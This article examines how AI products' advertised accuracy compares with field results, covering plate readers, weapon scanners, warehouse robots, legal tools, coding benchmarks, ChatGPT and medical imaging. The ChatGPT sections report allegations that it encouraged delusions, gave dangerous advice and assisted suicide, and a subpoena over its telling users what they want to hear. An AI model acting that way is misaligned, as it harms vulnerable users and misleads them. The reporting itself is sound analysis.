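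Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars from roadside poles. Software reads each license plate, compares it with a "hot list" of vehicles the police are looking for, and sends an alert if it finds a match.

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to felonies, and reported that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). Flock, the vendor, advertises an accuracy of more than 96% and has published at least two other accuracy figures. The 96% and the 71% aren't percentages of the same thing, although Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* presents them as a gap between a vendor's claim and reality.

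| Figure | Where it comes from | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| More than 96% correct | Flock | Characters on license plates, in optimal conditions |
| 93% correct | Flock, in a lawsuit | Whole plates |
| 9 in a million wrong | Flock's website | Alerts, counting only errors that someone flagged |
| 71% wrong | Roseville police | Alerts about stolen or felony vehicles |

The first figure comes from Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, which quotes the Business Insider investigation that revealed Roseville's problems. The second comes from *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the crisis-communications firm Red Banyan.

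Red Banyan points out that reading 96% of characters correctly is much less impressive than it sounds. A California plate usually has seven characters, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.96^7, or about 75%. Flock's figure of 93% for whole plates could still be consistent with the per-character figure, because errors may cluster (a dirty plate can cause several misreads at once) and "more than 96%" could mean 99%.

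A misread plate rarely causes an alert, because the wrong number has to match an entry on the hot list. But wanted cars are also rare. The table below shows how Roseville's alerts could have arisen if its cameras had made a hypothetical 10 million reads and read 75% of plates correctly.

| | Car on the hot list | Car not on the hot list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 416 | 1,011 | 1,427 |
| No alert | 139 | 9,998,434 | 9,998,573 |
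| Total | 555 | 9,999,445 | 10,000,000 |

Cameras would have misread the plates of about 2.5 million cars that nobody was looking for. If one in 2,500 of those wrong numbers were on the hot list, there would be about 1,000 false alerts. With 93% of plates read correctly, it would take about one in 700 to produce the same number. Both percentages can therefore be true. As in the medical examples, the rarity of real cases lowers the positive predictive value. Misreading an 8 as a 9 makes this worse, because the wrong number is still a valid plate that may belong to a stolen car.

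That doesn't confirm Flock's claim, because Roseville's review covers only alerts. It can't show how many other plates the cameras misread or how many wanted cars they missed. In the example, they missed 139 wanted cars, a quarter of the total. Carscoops reports that supervisors in Roseville did complain about missed reads.

### Nine errors in a million alerts

Flock's "nine in a million" is much easier to compare with Roseville's figure, because both are shares of alerts. Roseville's rate is about 708,000 per million. At Flock's rate, the chance of at least one misread among 1,427 alerts would be a little over 1%.

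The most likely explanation is that Flock counts only errors that someone flags, as ShotSpotter does. Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, which reported the claim in August 2026, could not verify it. Roseville's misreads alone would equal all the errors the claim allows in about 112 million alerts. Flock's network is large enough that it may send that many, so the claim could be literally true even if Roseville had flagged every error. But it would be of little use to a police department trying to estimate how many of its own alerts will be wrong.

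Flock doesn't dispute that Roseville had problems. According to Carscoops, the company says the city asked for rear-facing cameras placed higher and farther away than usual, and that the hardware was older. This setup could easily cause more misreads, and the 96% claim applies only in optimal conditions. But Flock knew about the errors, and one of its product managers told the department he was "writing code as we speak" to improve the system. Red Banyan reports that in April 2025, after the review period, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong.

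Data from a typical installation would show how unusual Roseville is. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, asked Flock whether it would allow a collaborative test and got no answer. Jon Polly, a security consultant, told Security Management that he doubts Flock's accuracy claims because its cameras resemble ordinary surveillance cameras and depend heavily on light and weather, but he did not present any measurements.

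None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot list entry and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then see the plate and read it back to the dispatcher before stopping the car. The police also say they use the cameras mostly to search for particular vehicles, a use the 71% figure doesn't cover.

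### When the camera is right and the list is wrong

In Los Angeles, outdated records put drivers at risk even when the cameras read plates correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read plates about 210.6 million times. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched but then discovered that the car wasn't stolen. Often the police had already recovered the car, or its owner had it back, and nobody had updated the hot list.

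These alerts came from cameras that another company, Axon, supplies for police cars, so they don't measure how well Flock's cameras read plates. Flock's chief executive blames the FBI's national database for many such problems, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*. Slashdot also quotes an error rate of 32.3% for the Los Angeles cameras. That figure is the 161 alerts divided by the sum of those alerts and the 337 that led to a recovered car. It therefore counts correctly read plates as camera errors and leaves out most of the alerts.

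The system issued about 50,000 alerts for 5,911 different plates. The 161 would be 2.7% of those plates, but this may be too low, because officers took no action or recorded none for 4,575 of the plates and may never have found out whether those cars were stolen. The inspector general warned that the department's data were not a complete or accurate record of what officers did.

The inspector general's report doesn't establish that officers stopped all the cars in the 161 cases, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes the cases as innocent people whom police pulled over. Such stops can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means calling for backup and drawing their guns.

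The LAPD let its Flock contract expire shortly after the report. Flock called this a pause and said it hoped to restore the partnership, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*.

Plate reader errors in other places have led to wrongful detentions. The Institute for Justice, a legal group that is suing cities over the cameras, keeps a list of cases. According to Red Banyan, the institute has catalogued at least 27 in which police stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint or jailed them, and found that machine error accounts for only about a third. That share is uncertain, because sources differ on the cause of at least one detention. The institute attributes the detention of a car reviewer and his wife in Minnesota to a misread plate, but 404 Media, describing what appears to be the same case, reports that a California police department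 had entered the car's plate as stolen.

### Evolv's scanners in the New York subway

Evolv, whose marketing led to an order from the US trade regulator, sells scanners that use AI to look for concealed weapons. New York began testing them at 20 subway stations in July 2024. According to CBS News, Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify a person carrying a gun.

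Over 30 days, police scanned 2,749 people and found 12 knives and no guns. There were also 118 false alarms. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the false positive rate as 4.29% of scans. If each knife set off its own alarm, only 12 of 130 alarms (9%) were for a weapon. If a station scanned 50,000 passengers a day, the 4.29% rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms daily.

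The pilot couldn't show how well the scanners detect guns. Officers may have found none because no passenger carried one, because the scanners missed them, or because people with guns avoided the scan. By the rule of three, finding no guns in 2,749 scans is compatible with up to about one gun per 900 passengers, even if the scanners never miss. In their statement, the police didn't say how many people refused to be scanned. To measure sensitivity, testers would have to carry guns through the scanners in bags like the ones passengers use.

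Evolv did not respond to inquiries about the pilot. Del Valle, a reporter at The Verge, describes records from seven months of use at an earlier Evolv installation in a Bronx hospital, where 50,000 of 194,000 scans set off an alarm and 85% of those alarms were false. About 22% of scans therefore led to a false alarm, five times the rate in the subway. The difference could come from the scanners' settings or from what people carry into a hospital. Although the hospital had a higher rate of false alarms, a larger share of its alarms were correct, 15% compared with 9% in the subway.

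### How these records became public

Auditors uncovered the New York gunshot figures and the problems with the Los Angeles hot lists, and both audits depended on police logs that outsiders couldn't see. New York's police had the data to calculate a confirmation rate but had never published one. The auditors had to match two sets of records by hand to work out how much time officers spent on alerts. When they recommended publishing this data regularly, the department neither agreed nor disagreed, and warned that people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret it.

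Journalists obtained other records through public records requests. Business Insider obtained the Roseville department's analysis and its emails with Flock, and the local news site Hell Gate obtained the Bronx hospital's figures. These requests worked because someone had already counted the false alarms; a department that doesn't record them has no figures to release.

The police released the subway results in a four-sentence statement, after Adams had promised for months to make them public. Lawsuits have so far added less to the record on these tools, although one prompted Flock to give an accuracy figure for whole plates, which is easier for customers to use than a figure for individual characters.

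Police have few legal duties to report such errors. California's plate reader law requires agencies to publish a usage and privacy policy, but the Los Angeles inspector general notes that it doesn't create a comprehensive statewide system of transparency or oversight. A 2025 law in the Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, goes further. Before stopping a car because of an alert, an officer must confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry or have an independent reason for suspicion. Each agency must also publish a yearly report that includes the number of cars it stopped because of alerts.

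Virginia's reports don't have to include the number of alerts or misreads. If Roseville had reported under the same rules, its 1,011 misreads would not have appeared, because none of them led to a stop. Virginia also exempts the system's data, including plate images, from public records requests, so a journalist there couldn't request the photographs and count the misreads.

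## Do warehouse robots, workplace AI and chatbots match their makers' claims?

Warehouse injuries are easier to check than police alerts because US employers must record them. Amazon files yearly injury figures for its warehouses with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. The figures include hours worked, so readers can calculate injury rates. Legal research tools, coding tools and chatbots have no equivalent log, so the evidence on them comes from tests, court decisions and their makers.

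### Are Amazon's robotic warehouses safer?

Machines take over much of the walking and heavy lifting in Amazon's robotic warehouses. In late 2023, when it had more than 750,000 mobile robots, Amazon said that its 2022 injury rates were lower at sites with robots than at sites without them. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* gives the differences as 15% for all recordable injuries and 18% for injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work.

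Critics had found the opposite in earlier data. According to Engadget, the news outlet Reveal calculated that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic sites than at other sites from 2016 to 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* reports that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% higher than at other sites.

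Amazon and the coalition count different injuries. OSHA's forms sort injuries into three groups: those that keep a worker at home, those that lead to lighter duties or a transfer, and others that need more than first aid. Amazon quotes one rate for the first group and another for all three. The coalition counts the first two groups as "serious". Amazon objects that a rate covering lighter duties includes minor injuries.

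A study of more than 140 Amazon warehouses by the business researchers Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran helps explain how both sides could be right. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. "Severe" covers broken bones, bad falls and anything else that makes a worker miss work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The minor injuries include sprains and strains that often lead to lighter duties, so the coalition would call many of them serious.

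The table applies the study's percentages to an invented conventional warehouse.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Conventional site | Robotic site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed work | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% lower |
| Lighter duties only | 3.0 | 5.3 | 77% higher |
| Both together | 5.0 | 6.5 | 30% higher |

Amazon could truthfully cite the first row, and the coalition the third. For injuries that cause missed work, the study found a bigger advantage than the 18% Amazon claimed, although the two figures may cover different years.

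Amazon's claim about all recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with the study. Given the study's percentages, total injuries would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the total at conventional sites. The 15% figure could still be correct for 2022, because both critics' figures end in 2019 and the robotic sites may have improved since. Sites with and without robots may also differ in the goods they handle and their workers' experience, which would affect all these comparisons.

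The pace of work probably explains much of the rise in minor injuries. Reveal reported that Amazon expected workers to grab and scan about 100 items an hour at conventional sites and up to 400 at robotic sites, according to Carrier Management (2020). In the study, minor injuries rose most around Prime Day and the winter holidays. Because the robots are there all year, this suggests that the workload matters more than the machines. In its 2022 safety report, Amazon attributed 55% of recordable injuries to musculoskeletal disorders, which include sprains and lower-back injuries, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023).

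If each worker at the robotic site in the table handles four times as many items, the site has only about a third as many injuries per item, but an employee's risk depends on hours worked, not items handled.

Amazon has also reported that, across the whole company, its global rate of recordable injuries fell 43% between 2019 and the end of 2025, and its rate of injuries causing missed work fell 70%, according to People Matters' *Amazon slashes workplace injuries 43%, lost-time incidents fall 70% in recent years*. These figures don't isolate the effect of robots, because Amazon also spent heavily on training and ergonomic changes.

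The 70% figure may partly reflect a decision to give more injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home. That can't explain the 43% fall, because the recordable rate includes injuries in both cases. Both rates are accurate only if the logs are complete, and OSHA has cited Amazon for failing to record injuries at some warehouses (Insurance Journal, 2023).

### Legal research tools and invented cases

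Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false information that looks real. In 2023, two lawyers in a US personal injury case, *Mata v. Avianca*, cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Companies that sell specialist legal tools said they had dealt with hallucinations. Their products first retrieve real legal documents, and an AI model then writes an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) quote 2023 claims by Casetext that such methods were "eliminating" hallucinations and by LexisNexis that citations were "hallucination-free".

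The Stanford researchers tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All three did so less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison, which would have supported a claim that they reduce hallucinations, but even one hallucination disproves a claim that they eliminate them.

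The test defined hallucination more broadly than some of the marketing did, counting answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source that didn't support them. LexisNexis could therefore be right that its citations led to real documents, while a lawyer who trusted the answers would still make mistakes. The researchers also chose the questions, so the range doesn't show how often the tools fail in everyday legal work.

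These results are for products from 2024, and the current versions may be much better. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cited the 17% to 33% range as evidence that such tools hallucinate. It also cited a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*.

Charlotin's database is more up to date. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-AI vendor Vaquill. The total grew by about five cases a day, but it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI.

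A case usually enters the database only if a court finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. The count therefore also depends on how many people use AI, how carefully they check its output, and how often judges and opposing lawyers notice a mistake. In this invented example, all of these except the checking change explicitly:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
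| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 (2%) | 4,000 (1%) |
| Share of those that a court catches | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 200 | 800 |

The number of cases quadruples even though the error rate halves. Courts may well be getting better at catching invented citations, because Charlotin has developed software that checks references automatically.

The database also provides little information about the products in the Stanford test. Many entries involve ChatGPT or a tool that the court didn't identify, and some involve people representing themselves. Researchers could estimate an error rate for filings written with AI by checking every citation in a random sample of them. To measure the error rate of a research tool by itself, they would need a sample of its answers before any lawyer corrected them.

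### Would a maintainer accept the code?

AI companies often report their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change, so a model that scores 60% may not be able to handle 60% of a company's own coding problems.

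For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

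The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

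The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which is based on only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. At 54%, the difference would shrink to roughly 15 points, which is still substantial.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style, which is usually easier to correct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, so at least part of the shortfall was shrinking. METR found weak evidence that test scores were nonetheless rising faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best available when they were released.

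The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work. But METR also made approval easier by telling the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests. The study can't show how models released since September 2025 would perform.

Benchmark scores can be too low as well as too high. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, some tests are so specific to the original programmer's solution that they reject other correct ones. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

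Scores also depend on the software a model works through. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to that software and to the limits on how much text models could process raised scores significantly. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning models may have seen the problems or answers in training.

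Neither the tests nor the maintainers' decisions show whether AI saves programmers time. To measure this, METR ran a controlled trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The trial is now dated, since it predates three of the five models in METR's 2026 study and every model released since.

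Acceptance rates help explain how a capable model can waste time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, while prompting an AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the developer accepts half of the AI's changes and does the other tasks by hand, the average is 50 minutes per task, a saving of 10 minutes. If the developer accepts only a third, the average rises to 60 minutes and the AI saves no time. These averages would be lower if developers could quickly repair the changes they rejected.

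### ChatGPT and people in distress

A chatbot's mistakes can be much more serious when a user is suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how often GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines after an update, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3, 2025. The last two columns compare the fall in unsatisfactory responses on OpenAI's tests, calculated from the scores, with the company's estimate of the fall in real use.

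| Type of conversation | Score before | Score after | Fall on the test | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

For self-harm and suicide, the estimated improvement in real use was slightly larger than the improvement on the test, but the estimate also reflected other safeguards OpenAI had added. For the other two types, the improvement on the test was larger than the estimated improvement in real use. OpenAI produced all of these figures itself.

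ChatGPT's 91% score comes from a test on more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to provoke a bad response. The company warned that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use, where the failure rate with suicidal users could be much lower than 9%. Readers can't work out that rate because OpenAI gave only the percentage by which it fell, not the rate before or after.

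That missing rate matters because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 15 people a week per million users, rising to 135 if it responded badly to 9%.

People also disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated score of 91% therefore depends heavily on the guidelines used to produce it, and other experts might write different ones.

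### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They still have to prove these allegations.

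Other states have made similar claims. Florida sued in June. Texas accuses OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that "often gives harmful advice", in the words of Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", while accepting that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning,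 information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

Those averages reveal little about the teenagers most at risk. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 1% used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

The lawsuits and OpenAI's scores are compatible. A chatbot that passes 91% of difficult test conversations could still cause every harm the states describe, because even a low failure rate produces many failures among so many users. A list of harmful conversations can't show that the score was wrong or that ChatGPT "often" gives harmful advice. The complaints also cover matters outside the three tests, such as medical and tax advice, and OpenAI has changed its models since October 2025.

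### What usage data would give a rate?

To calculate how often ChatGPT fails people in distress, researchers would need to know in how many conversations users showed signs of distress, and in what share of those ChatGPT responded badly. They would need both figures for each version of the model, and separately for minors. Clinicians independent of OpenAI could judge a random sample of the responses. If they found 10 bad responses in 1,000 such conversations, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

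Finding the relevant conversations is the hard part. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose its detector flags 1,000 messages per million, including 400 of those 500. Reviewers could read all 1,000 and see how ChatGPT responded to the 400. The other 100 would be scattered among 999,000 unflagged messages, about one in every 10,000. ChatGPT may have handled those conversations worst, because it could easily miss the same signs as the detector.

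Reviewers would therefore also need a very large sample of unflagged messages, or another way to find the missing cases, such as reports from families and crisis services. OpenAI holds the messages, but state investigators may obtain some of the relevant records. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, demanding information about how ChatGPT treats minors and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

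Even with complete chat records, researchers could only calculate how often ChatGPT gives bad responses. To estimate how often it causes harm, they would also have to find out what happened to users afterwards and compare them with similar people who hadn't used a chatbot.

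## Why do products do worse in the field than in tests?

The best evidence on how often AI loses accuracy outside the place that built it comes from medical imaging, where researchers have often measured accuracy in both settings. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 70 (81%) did worse on outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for 42 of them, including 21 that lost at least 0.10, equivalent to an AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.80. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, made 77 such comparisons and found an average loss of 6%, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

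Both reviews cover published algorithms, many of which never became products. Yu and colleagues also had to combine different accuracy measures. The outside datasets were typically small, so chance affected individual results, but chance alone should raise about as many results as it lowers. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic linked to the size of the loss, so explaining a loss requires studies that change one thing at a time.

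### Case mix

Suppose a detector finds 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. In its maker's test, 80% of the cases are severe, but in a clinic that later uses it, only 30% are. The table shows the results per 100 people with the disease.

| | Severe cases found | Mild cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set (80 severe, 20 mild) | 76 | 12 | 88% |
| Clinic (30 severe, 70 mild) | 28.5 | 42 | 70.5% |

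Sensitivity falls by 17.5 percentage points even though the product has not changed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed among high-risk people typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity among low-risk people. A clinic with low-risk patients may therefore miss more cases but see fewer false alarms.

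Breast density has a similar effect on mammography software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports an AUC of 0.955 for the least dense breasts and 0.857 for the densest. Interval cancers were also six times as common in the densest group. When researchers counted only cancers found at screening, performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so the harder-to-detect interval cancers seem to explain most of the decline.

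### Equipment and data entry

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one version of a commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. With the same threshold for every machine, the product found 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on Philips machines. It scored Philips images about 10 points lower out of 100, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An executive at the vendor said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

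Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines raised sensitivity on them to 77.1%. The researchers still considered this poor and suggested that some programmes may need to stop using AI on certain devices. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

An incomplete or misleading description is a chatbot's equivalent of a poor image. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. The study also tested the models alone, so the results can show whether accuracy was lost in the models themselves or in people's use of them.

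| Stage | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points, happened during the conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The second loss, at least 34 points, happened because participants didn't pick out the right suggestions. This was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. People without a model identified conditions better than people who used one, and did about equally well at deciding what care to seek.

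The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But more recent work with simulated patients suggests that results still depend on the input. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models were about as accurate in an ordinary dialogue as when they answered a single question, but much less accurate when the simulated patient gave a biased account. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models' advice on whether a patient needs care also changed with the tone of the message and the patient's gender, even when neither was clinically relevant.

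### Thresholds, updates and drift

A product can rank patients as well as its maker reports and still be unusable at the maker's threshold. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a product called Mia on a Scottish screening service's past mammograms. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. At the preset threshold, it caught 98.3% of the 303 cancers found at screening, but it would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with about 5% in the actual service. A hospital that checked only sensitivity would not have seen this problem. A threshold set with local data cut the recall rate to 13.0%, which would have avoided about 16,000 recalls among 45,444 screens but missed 21 more of the cancers.

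The same study included a natural experiment, in which the service upgraded the software on four of its X-ray units at different times. After each upgrade, Mia recalled far more women. With a single local threshold, its monthly recall rates were 8% to 13% before the upgrades and 24% to 39% after them. Mia hadn't changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly stable. The jumps followed the upgrades rather than a shared date, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain them.

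In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Google's mammography system using data from around 2016. They then ran it at 12 London sites from late 2023, about seven years later, without affecting patient care. AUC stayed at 0.98, but the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer scanners probably contributed to the high recall rates, but the human readers' habits and the mix of patients had changed too.

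This gradual loss of accuracy, called drift, is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis by Vela and colleagues that found drift in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against treating that figure as the share of medical products that will degrade. Drift is easier to notice when it produces too many alerts. If scores drift downward, the product raises fewer alerts, and a screening programme may not find out until the missed cancers cause symptoms.

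Updates to the AI product can do damage as well, as with the Waymo release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

### Over-reliance and ignored advice

Most vendors test the product alone, but in use a person often makes the final decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

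| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so these figures don't transfer directly to practice. The experiment also didn't include the same radiologists' unaided ratings, and correct suggestions may have improved the figures in the middle column.

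AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less intently. On cases where the software raised false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

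Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers. Readers would find about 7 of the other 10 without the software but only about 4 with it, a loss of about three. The software still helps overall if its marks help readers find more than three extra cancers among the 90. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers overall, so over-reliance can't have cancelled the benefit there.

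Experience may protect some readers from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

People can also lose the benefit of a product by ignoring its output. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

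### Test questions in the training data

A language model can score well on a public test because it has already seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this in four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted a leak only if the model wrote another question from the same test with its reference answer.

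Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a model could have solved some leaked problems anyway, or too lenient, because paraphrased leaks go undetected.

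Altering a test can also help detect memorization. The same researchers reran 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. But on a separate test, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output sometimes included grading rules that weren't in its instructions. In a task about harmonizing a melody, its output listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked.

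Leakage affects some benchmarks much more than others. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated problems from two coding benchmarks and recalculated the ten best scores on each. Those scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench.

### Choosing which result to publish

A vendor can mislead customers with an accurate figure if it runs several tests and publishes only the best result. Suppose a product has a true sensitivity of 85% everywhere, and its maker tests it at 10 hospitals with 100 cancers each. On average, the best of the 10 results will be about 90%, purely by chance. A hospital that buys the product should expect a sensitivity about 5 points below the published figure, even if its patients and equipment are identical to those in the test.

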